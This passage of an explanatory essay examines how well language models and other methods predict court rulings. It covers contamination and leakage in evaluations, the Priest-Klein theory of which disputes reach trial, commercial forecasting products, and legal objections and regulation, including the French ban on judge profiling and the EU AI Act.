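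The program probably didn't often find the judgment it was supposed to predict. If it had, it would have got far more than 22% of the sentences right, especially after training that rewarded correct answers. It is harder to rule out that Qwen's original training data contained some of the judgments. Testing it on judgments from after its training cutoff would rule that out, though the task would still be outcome classification.

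### Indian appeals

Vichara, a program by Nair and Anish for Supreme Court of India cases, has a similar contamination risk. Its F1 score of 0.80 is based on 56 decisions from 2020 or earlier. It uses the language model GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, after the judgments and a research collection with their outcomes had been online for years.

Contamination may not have changed the score much, though, because Vichara's input includes nearly the whole judgment, and having the case in its training data as well would add little.

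## Why some cases are harder to predict than others

A forecast can fail because the model is poor or because nothing available before the decision shows which side will win. More training data would not help in the second case. In the 2024 Supreme Court term, Stiglitz's language model and the human players of FantasySCOTUS had similar accuracy on each kind of case. Each correctly predicted 20 of the 23 unanimous decisions, eight of the nine 6–3 decisions and six of the eight 5–4 decisions. On the ten 7–2 decisions, the model got six right and the players five, about as many as random guessing would.

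The players had more information than the model, so a weakness they share with it suggests that some of the difficulty is in the cases. This evidence is weak, because there were only ten cases and the breakdown does not show whether the players and the model missed the same ones. Stiglitz suggests that lopsided decisions can be hard to predict because they often depend on a technical question. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man appealed against his conviction for making false statements to a federal agency that insures bank deposits. The question was whether the law covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually sceptical of criminal defendants. They voted to reverse it, perhaps because they also care about the exact words of a statute.

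### Which disputes reach a judge

Court records contain more hard cases than ordinary legal life does, because people with an obvious case have good reason to settle it. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, turned this idea into a model. Each side estimates the chance that the plaintiff will win, and they go to trial if:

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × stakes > joint saving from settling

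Suppose that the plaintiff is suing for 100,000 and that settling would save the two sides 24,000 between them.

| | Far apart | Close together |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Defendant's estimate | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gap × stakes | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Joint saving | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

If settling would save each side half of the 24,000, the plaintiff with a 70% estimate expects 70,000 minus 12,000 from a trial and will accept no less than 58,000. The defendant expects to lose 40,000 plus 12,000 and will pay no more than 52,000, so they cannot agree on a settlement. With estimates of 90% and 85%, the plaintiff would accept 78,000 and the defendant would pay up to 97,000, so any sum in between would leave both better off than a trial.

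Priest and Klein connected this rule about disagreement to close cases by placing every dispute on a line, according to how badly the defendant behaved. The plaintiff wins if the case is past a certain threshold. Both sides know the threshold, but each can only estimate where the case lies. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give an example in which the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly at the threshold, she puts her chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. With 100,000 at stake, they value the case 34,000 apart, which is enough to lead to a trial. If she thinks her case is two standard deviations short of the threshold, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. The same disagreement about the facts matters much less in a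 clear case than in a close one, so clear cases tend to settle and drop out of the data.

Priest and Klein also predicted that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, the share of trials won by plaintiffs approaches 50%, whatever the law says. Only cases very close to the threshold would still go to trial, and about half of those lie on each side. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that this follows from the model under several conditions. The two sides must have equal stakes, which they don't if, for example, a doctor is also worried about her reputation. They must settle whenever a mutually acceptable sum exists. Their estimates must also be very accurate, so that nearly everyone settles. Priest and Klein thought nearly everyone did settle in the United States, because only about 1% of cases went to trial. However, judges there decide many cases on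 written motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. In other countries it is often 20% or lower, so many clear cases must still reach a judge.

### Evidence for and against the theory

There is fairly good evidence that settlement is selective. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

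This selection, though, removed strong claims and left weaker ones rather than favouring close cases. One explanation is that doctors know more than their patients about what went wrong, so they settle if they made a mistake and prefer to go to trial if they didn't. In models where one side knows more, plaintiffs can win any share of trials, and the cases that reach court may be rather one-sided. A forecaster might then do well by usually predicting a win for the doctor.

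Other results are mixed:

- Joel Waldfogel found that plaintiffs won close to 50% of trials in types of case where only about 10% went to trial, but that the rate varied widely where trials were common. This fits the theory.
- Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that settlements and court awards in New York were similar on average and in their spread. Selection there may have been small or absent.
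- In Taiwan, where fewer than 25% of cases settle, Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, at first found evidence for the 50% prediction. The revised version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models*, reports strong support for the settlement rule but "at best weak support" for the 50% prediction.

Gelbach (2016) proved that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the results of any other litigation model. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell from data on settlements and verdicts which explanation is right, even if one fits the data well.

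### A test with predicted probabilities

A 50% win rate can also occur when every trial is predictable, if half the plaintiffs are certain to win and the other half are certain to lose. Stiglitz therefore used his model's predicted probabilities of reversal for the 2024 term instead of the results. They clustered a little above 50%, with an average of 65%, and few were close to 0% or 100%. The Supreme Court also chooses its cases and prefers those it suspects the lower court got wrong, which would explain why the average was above 50%. Stiglitz concludes that the predictions largely support Priest and Klein.

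The predictions are weaker evidence that the cases were evenly balanced than they appear, because even a well-calibrated model will give all the cases similar probabilities if it has little information about them. The model's probabilities also seem to have been too close to 50%. If they had been accurate and had followed the bell curve that Stiglitz fits to them, the model would have predicted about 38 of the 56 cases correctly, but it predicted 46. Luck may explain some of the difference, but any remainder would mean that the cases were less evenly balanced than the predictions imply.

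The probabilities were still useful for identifying hard cases. All ten of the model's errors were in cases where it gave its prediction a probability below 75%.

### Criminal procedure, judicial power and June

Stiglitz also compared areas of law. "Judicial power" covers disputes about which cases courts may hear and how they may hear them. The last column follows from his precision and recall figures.

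| Area | Votes correct | Cases correct | Cases correct if always "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 69% of 89 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Economic activity | 71% of 143 | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Judicial power | 77% of 108 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

He suggests that low predictability may be a sign of discretion. Where a good model fails, the rules may not settle the case, leaving the judges to choose. This matters because people can plan around the law only if they can foresee how courts will apply it. But he lists two other explanations. The model may have learned less about some areas of law, just as language models write worse code in rarely used programming languages. Litigants may also behave differently. A defendant facing prison will pursue an argument that a company would drop, so criminal appeals may raise more doubtful legal arguments.

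Stiglitz thinks a gap in the model's knowledge is unlikely, because large models are trained on text about nearly every area of law, but his own results give some reason for doubt. Without the oral argument, the model did much worse on criminal procedure than on most other areas. When the oral argument was included, the difference largely disappeared in its vote predictions, although only the input had changed and not the law. Judicial power cases were not always easy to predict either, since the classification trees of 2002 did badly on them while the experts did well.

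He replies to the point about litigants that the law should be especially predictable where people's liberty is at stake. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't show whether judges' discretion caused the errors, and neither does the sample. Eleven of twelve predictions were correct in judicial power, against six of ten in criminal procedure. If the two areas were equally predictable, a gap at least this large in favour of judicial power would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The two areas were also picked from six after the results were known.

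The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, compared with 67% of those from March to May, even though the Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until June. Stiglitz's explanation is that the June cases divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. If so, high predictability doesn't prove that the law is clear, because a model can learn how the justices divide without learning any rule that a citizen could follow.

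The June result may not last, because expecting ideological splits often misled the language models that Stillwell and Harrington tested on the following term.

### When the judges disagree

A good model should perhaps make less confident predictions about cases on which the judges disagree. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tested this on about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They extracted the votes from the end of each judgment, where the Court gives results such as "by nine votes to eight". Only about 7% of the 17,604 alleged violations divided the judges.

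A hierarchical transformer received the facts from the judgment and the articles that the applicant had invoked, and predicted which of those articles the state had violated. Its F1 score was 0.69 in unanimous cases and 0.54 in split ones. The researchers compared it with a copy trained without the facts. Including the facts typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 1.7 in unanimous cases, but slightly reduced it in split cases.

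The model was therefore worse at predicting cases that divided the judges, but it did not do noticeably worse as the division grew. The correlation was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because the test set had only 112 split votes and most had a single dissenter, so the degree of division varied little.

The model's confidence also did not match the judges' votes. In split cases, its probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who found one by 41 percentage points on average. Training the model on vote shares instead of yes-or-no outcomes barely changed this. A standard correction that makes every probability less extreme reduced the gap to 28 points in split cases but increased it from 25 to 37 points in unanimous cases. The correction did not make the model better at identifying which cases would divide the judges.

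Split votes can explain only a small part of the model's errors, because 1,463 of the 1,575 test votes were unanimous. When the model gets a unanimous case wrong, the cause is more likely to be the model or its input, although judges sometimes join the majority despite having doubts.

A divided court can also be easy to predict. The American 6–3 decisions were among the easiest to predict in the 2024 term because the model had information about the justices and their usual alliances. The European model had no information about who was on the panel.

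### Why there is no single ceiling

The highest accuracy a forecaster can expect for a court depends on what the forecaster knows, although researchers sometimes treat the best score so far as the limit. Suppose that, judging by the briefs, each of 100 appeals has a 65% chance of reversal. A forecaster who has only the briefs can expect to get at most 65 right. After the oral argument, 50 of the appeals have a 90% chance of reversal and the other 50 have a 40% chance. The court will still reverse about 65, but a forecaster who heard the argument can expect to get 75 right, 45 by predicting reversal in the first group and 30 by predicting affirmance in the second. In Priest and Klein's model, the facts decide every case, so someone who knew all of them exactly could predict every outcome.

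The limit also depends on which cases reach the court. The US Supreme Court picks a few dozen disputes a year, many of them because lower courts disagreed. A routine criminal court also has to take clear cases, such as a shoplifter caught on camera. The shop usually can't end the prosecution by settling, so these cases stay in the records. Prosecutors mostly drop weak cases, which raises the share of clear ones. When accusers could settle, settlement also affected which criminal cases reached a verdict. Klerman and Lee describe private prosecutions in the thirteenth century, when judges briefly took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. The rate of guilty verdicts differed by a factor of more than two between settled and contested cases.

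This is one reason why models predicted the charge in Chinese criminal cases with about 95% accuracy, though it also helped that the facts they were given came from finished judgments. They predicted the right sentence range for the same cases less than 60% of the time. The limit on accuracy therefore depends on the question, even for one court and one kind of input. Human scores don't provide a general limit either. Indian legal experts reached 94%, but they had read the court's reasoning.

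When a new method predicts a court's decisions much more accurately than earlier methods, the first thing to check is leakage, where the model's input contains clues to the outcome that come from the judgment itself. Leakage is very common in this field and produces the same jump in accuracy as a real signal that others may have missed. One warning sign is a model that does as well on close cases as on obvious ones. The facts of a close case give weaker evidence of who will win, but the wording of the judgment can reveal the winner in either kind of case.

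Forecasts published before a ruling, like those of the three legal products in *Chatrie v. United States*, can't have taken the answer from it. The products' correct answer was not the obvious one. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) notes that, after the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Supreme Court seemed inclined to allow the police to use geofence warrants. One case doesn't show that the products are better than reporters.

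## Who uses predictions, the objections, and the law

According to Stillwell and Harrington, lawyers increasingly use language models to forecast how cases will end, and companies were already selling them other kinds of prediction. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) lists litigants, law firms, activists, insurers and litigation funders among those with a strong interest in forecasts. An insurer must decide how much to set aside for a claim. A litigation funder pays a claimant's legal costs in return for a share of the winnings, and loses its money if the claim fails.

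### What the products predict

Lex Machina, owned by LexisNexis, sells statistics on past litigation, such as how often a judge has granted summary judgment. If a judge has granted 30 of 40 requests, a lawyer has a majority baseline for that judge, but the record doesn't show whether the next request is stronger or weaker than usual. The advertising that Stiglitz quotes goes further, offering to help users "predict outcomes and gain a competitive edge". Trellis sells similar data on judges in state trial courts, and Pre/Dicta forecasts rulings on motions that could end a case early.

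Blue J, a Toronto company co-founded by the law professor Anthony Niblett, predicts the results of tax disputes. Users of its original product answer questions about the facts, such as whether a worker owns the tools and can turn down jobs, and the product estimates how likely a court is to treat the worker as an employee. Because the user codes the facts, a wrong answer on a disputed point produces a forecast for a case with different facts, as it does with SHYSTER.

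Buyers have little independent evidence of how accurate such products are. The National Law Review's test of three legal products covered only one Supreme Court case, and Stillwell and Harrington tested general-purpose models. An outsider could check Lex Machina's counts against court records. To test Blue J properly, in line with Medvedeva and McBride's checklist, an outsider would have to enter the facts of pending disputes as a tax adviser knows them, then compare the predictions with the eventual rulings.

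### Forecasts in settlement talks

A forecast can help two sides settle by bringing their expectations closer together. In the Priest and Klein example, the two sides went to trial over 100,000 because the plaintiff put the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant put it at 40%, although settling would have saved them 12,000 each. If both had seen the same forecast and moved halfway towards it, the gap between their expected awards would have fallen from 30,000 to 15,000. That is less than the 24,000 they would have saved between them, so they could have agreed on a settlement that both preferred to trial.

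| Forecast | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Difference in value | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30,000 | None |
| 55% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 15,000 | 50,500 to 59,500 |
| 90% | 80% | 65% | 15,000 | 68,000 to 77,000 |

If the plaintiff's real chance of winning is 55%, the 90% forecast is badly wrong. It still makes a settlement possible, but the defendant pays about 17,500 more. A rise in settlements is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

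Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (2025), in which forecasts of legal outcomes narrowed the difference between people's beliefs. This supports the first step of the argument. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports a field experiment on ongoing cases in Mexico's largest labour court. Giving the parties predictions for their own case doubled the settlement rate and shortened the average case, but only when the worker was there to receive the prediction. One explanation is that lawyers did not pass the information on, or had their own reasons for continuing. Giving information to workers before they had contacted a lawyer also led to more settlements before a suit began. If this holds elsewhere, selling predictions only to lawyers may produce fewer settlements than showing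 them to clients.

Litigants may have little reason to buy a forecast of their case. Gans, in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, considers a forecast that nearly settles who will win. A plaintiff who buys it will show it to the defendant if it is favourable. If she keeps quiet, the defendant can infer that it was unfavourable, so both sides learn the likely result either way. Since they can foresee this, they do better to settle at once and save the price of the forecast. But if they start with different beliefs about the case, each expects the forecast to favour their own side, and buying it is the only way to resolve the disagreement.

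### People without lawyers

A cheap forecast could matter most to people who can't afford a lawyer. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Alexander cites a 2017 American survey in which 71% of low-income households had had a civil legal problem in the past year. They got inadequate help or none with 86% of those problems. A tenant without a lawyer might learn from a forecast that an eviction is worth fighting. But problems that never reach a court produce no judgments to train a model on, so its training cases may not resemble the tenant's.

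Giving people a tool doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave new software for predicting sentences to public defenders, the lawyers who represent poor defendants. They call the experiment a failure in some respects, and expect change to come to law more slowly than many people think.

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, expect the better tools to go to richer litigants and widen the advantage they already have. They propose that all parties should have equal access to such technology, and that anyone who uses it during a case should at least tell the judge and the other side. Disclosure alone would help a poor litigant only a little, because they would know that the other side has a forecast but still not have one themselves.

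### Correlation and legal reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell's main objection is that researchers who predict rulings from text mistake correlation for legal reasoning. They compare this approach to forecasting a storm's path from 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. They criticize a 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues, in which the most predictive topic for private and family life included "son", "body", "result" and "russian", a list no lawyer would give as a reason for a ruling.

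They also argue that with enough data on the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, a researcher could find some pattern that predicts the rulings equally well. This is a good argument against a formula tested only on the cases used to build it, such as Ulmer's. It is much weaker against a formula tested on held-back cases, where an accidental pattern normally stops working. Aletras and colleagues held back cases, although from the same years as the cases used to build their model.

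A reliable correlation may be enough for someone deciding whether to sue, just as a farmer can use a weather forecast without understanding the physics. The objection is much stronger when a court acts on the prediction. Aletras and colleagues suggested using their method to find likely violations and prioritize those cases. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that such a system might put complaints about sons ahead of those about daughters, or Russian cases ahead of Polish ones, because of which cases were in the training data. A person whose complaint was delayed for this reason would have no legal argument to rebut.

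Prediction can also spread a bias that it reveals. If judges unfairly reject a certain kind of claim, an accurate model will give such claims poor odds. Lawyers who rely on it may stop bringing them, which gives judges fewer chances to rule differently. Better accuracy does not solve this problem, because the forecasts are already correct.

### What a judge could learn

A party wants to know what the judge will do, but the judge has to decide what the law requires and give reasons. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) ask what a judge would learn from a bare prediction, such as "the plaintiff wins", by a program that got 80% of such cases right in testing. To apply that figure to new cases, the judge must assume that courts still decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases is the same, and that the program was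 right for the right reasons. Even then, the 80% describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more about the case at hand than which group it belongs to.

They illustrate this with an urn that contains 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only this should expect to draw a red ball. But suppose the person who filled the urn explains that the red balls went in first and the blue ones on top, without mixing. A ball from the top is now probably blue, and it would be irrational to stick to the 80% estimate for red. Likewise, a program may always be right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. The judge can find out which kind of case she has only by studying it, and then she no longer needs the prediction.

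Supporters of prediction point out that doctors consult programs that recognise skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken answer that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that a microscope can show which was right. A program that predicts rulings performs a different task from the judge, and its prediction counts as correct even when the ruling it predicts is legally mistaken. If every judge followed the program, its accuracy would rise to 100%, however bad the rulings were.

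Bex and Prakken conclude that judges should never use predictions that lack legal explanations. This seems right for a program that offers only a verdict and a test score, but the urn example doesn't cover every case. A new judge may know everything in a tenant's file and still not know that her colleagues nearly always give such tenants more time to pay. She could learn this from a forecast based on their rulings and then look up their reasons. Bex and Prakken also reject probabilities for single cases, partly because a program can assign a high probability to the wrong outcome. A calibration test would at least measure how often that happens.

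Turning predictions directly into rulings would change the value of claims. Ignoring legal costs, a 60% chance of winning 100,000 is worth about 60,000 in settlement talks, and a 40% chance about 40,000. If a court ruled for the plaintiff whenever the predicted chance was above 50%, the first claim would be worth 100,000 and the second nothing. Casey and Niblett (2025) reject such a rule because it would significantly change case outcomes. They expect it to disrupt settlements most.

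A judge who only consults a prediction may still feel pressure to follow it. Stiglitz quotes Chief Justice Roberts, who said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage". Public trust could also suffer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging.

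### Foreseeable law

Markou (2026), in *Judged in Advance*, objects to prediction even when it is accurate and unbiased. He argues that the law's authority depends on people acting first and a court later judging what they did and giving public reasons. Once lawyers use forecast odds to choose, settle and plan cases, the forecast takes effect before any judgment, and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. He considers this a loss of legal freedom, the space in which a person "acts first and is judged later".

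One reply is that people have always anticipated rulings. Holmes thought clients paid lawyers to do this, and most disputes that settle do so because someone has guessed how a trial would go. Stiglitz cites the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller in support of foreseeable law, and Markou relies on both for his own argument. Stiglitz's and Markou's views are compatible if people need to know only the rule in advance, and its application to them stays open until a court has heard them. But a model may forecast the outcome without supplying the rule, as probably happened with the Supreme Court's June cases.

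Markou's concern becomes more practical if many people rely on similar forecasts. Models learn from past decisions, and Baade warned in 1963 that feedback from prediction could make the law rigid. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent that allowed segregation, and Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have forecast a loss. Marshall's side went ahead anyway, so a forecast of defeat does not stop every such case. Stiglitz expects the law to develop more slowly, not to stop developing, and thinks the greater loss would be in minor cases, where courts gradually refine a rule.

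Settlements also produce no published reasons. According to research that Stiglitz cites, American state courts already decide fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts than they used to, and this has left the law on them less developed. If prediction had the same effect more widely, future models would have fewer and less informative judgments to learn from. Their forecasts might then get worse, and more disputes might return to court. That would limit the damage, but Stiglitz doesn't assume the result would be healthy.

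### The French ban

France restricts one kind of prediction by law. *Amendement No 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, November 2018) proposed a ban that became part of article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019. The ban forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of *magistrats* (judges and prosecutors) or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. It covers the ordinary and administrative courts. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros, and sanctions under data protection law can also apply.

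Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings showing that one judge was harsher than another, or more inclined to side with women than with men. Members of parliament who challenged the law argued that knowing more about judges' decisions would make litigants more equal. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing a court for its judges. It found that the ban neither made an unjustified distinction between litigants nor breached the right to a fair procedure.

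Because the ban covers "purpose or effect", a company can't escape it by saying that it only wanted to help clients. A French version of the Supreme Court models, with a forecast for each named judge, would clearly be banned, but a model that predicts rulings from the facts, without data on who decided, would not. It is less certain whether the ban covers research with pseudonyms. The study of thirteen French family judges used pseudonyms to comply with privacy law, but someone has to use the real identities to group the rulings by judge.

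The ban also does not affect what lawyers learn from experience, so a firm that appears before the same judge every month still knows her habits, unlike a person with a single case. A milder option was to regulate predictive tools. The law professor Loïc Cadiet recommended in January 2018 that they be subject to transparency rules, light public supervision and certification, according to a written answer from the justice ministry in the Assemblée nationale.

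France may go further and remove the names. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group almost unanimously favoured hiding the names of judges, registry staff and lawyers in the free public database, mainly because judges receive insults and threats on social media. Publishers and legal technology companies could still get fuller versions under paid agreements with the Court of Cassation, and the 2019 ban would stay in force.

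### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its high-risk category includes AI that a court, or someone acting for it, uses to help research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to particular facts. The category also includes similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, meet standards for data and accuracy, and make human oversight possible.

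A program that advises a judge on the likely ruling would probably be high-risk. The same program falls outside this category when a law firm, an insurer or a litigation funder uses it, because none of them is a court. Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, also fall outside it. Sorting complaints by their predicted chance of success is harder to classify, because a court might call it administration, but it affects whose case a judge hears first.

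These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a court buying such a system has to check the amended timetable.

### Courts' control of the data

Stiglitz suggests that courts could influence how predictable they are by changing what they publish, without regulating software. He thinks the best level of prediction is between none and perfect, and describes three choices on which courts already differ.

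| Choice | Helps prediction | Hinders prediction |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties learn who will judge an appeal | About two months before the argument (D.C. Circuit) | On the morning of the argument (Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits) |
| Who signs the opinion | Each judge writes separately (the former House of Lords) | The opinion is unsigned (some US Supreme Court decisions) |
| Whether dissents are public | Yes (US courts) | No (Court of Justice of the European Union) |

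The first choice is the easiest to change, because it affects neither the ruling nor the reasons for it. The D.C. Circuit announced its panels early partly because it hoped some parties would settle, which would reduce its workload. Announcing panels early would make no difference at the US Supreme Court, where all the justices normally hear every case.

The other two measures, hiding judges' authorship and hiding dissents, would do more harm. They would keep the same information from the public as from the companies, and might change how judges decide. Stiglitz acknowledges this and rules out unsigned decisions without reasons as a way to limit prediction. Such measures would also have little effect on models that predict from the facts. Most classifiers for the European Court of Human Rights never used the judges' names or votes.
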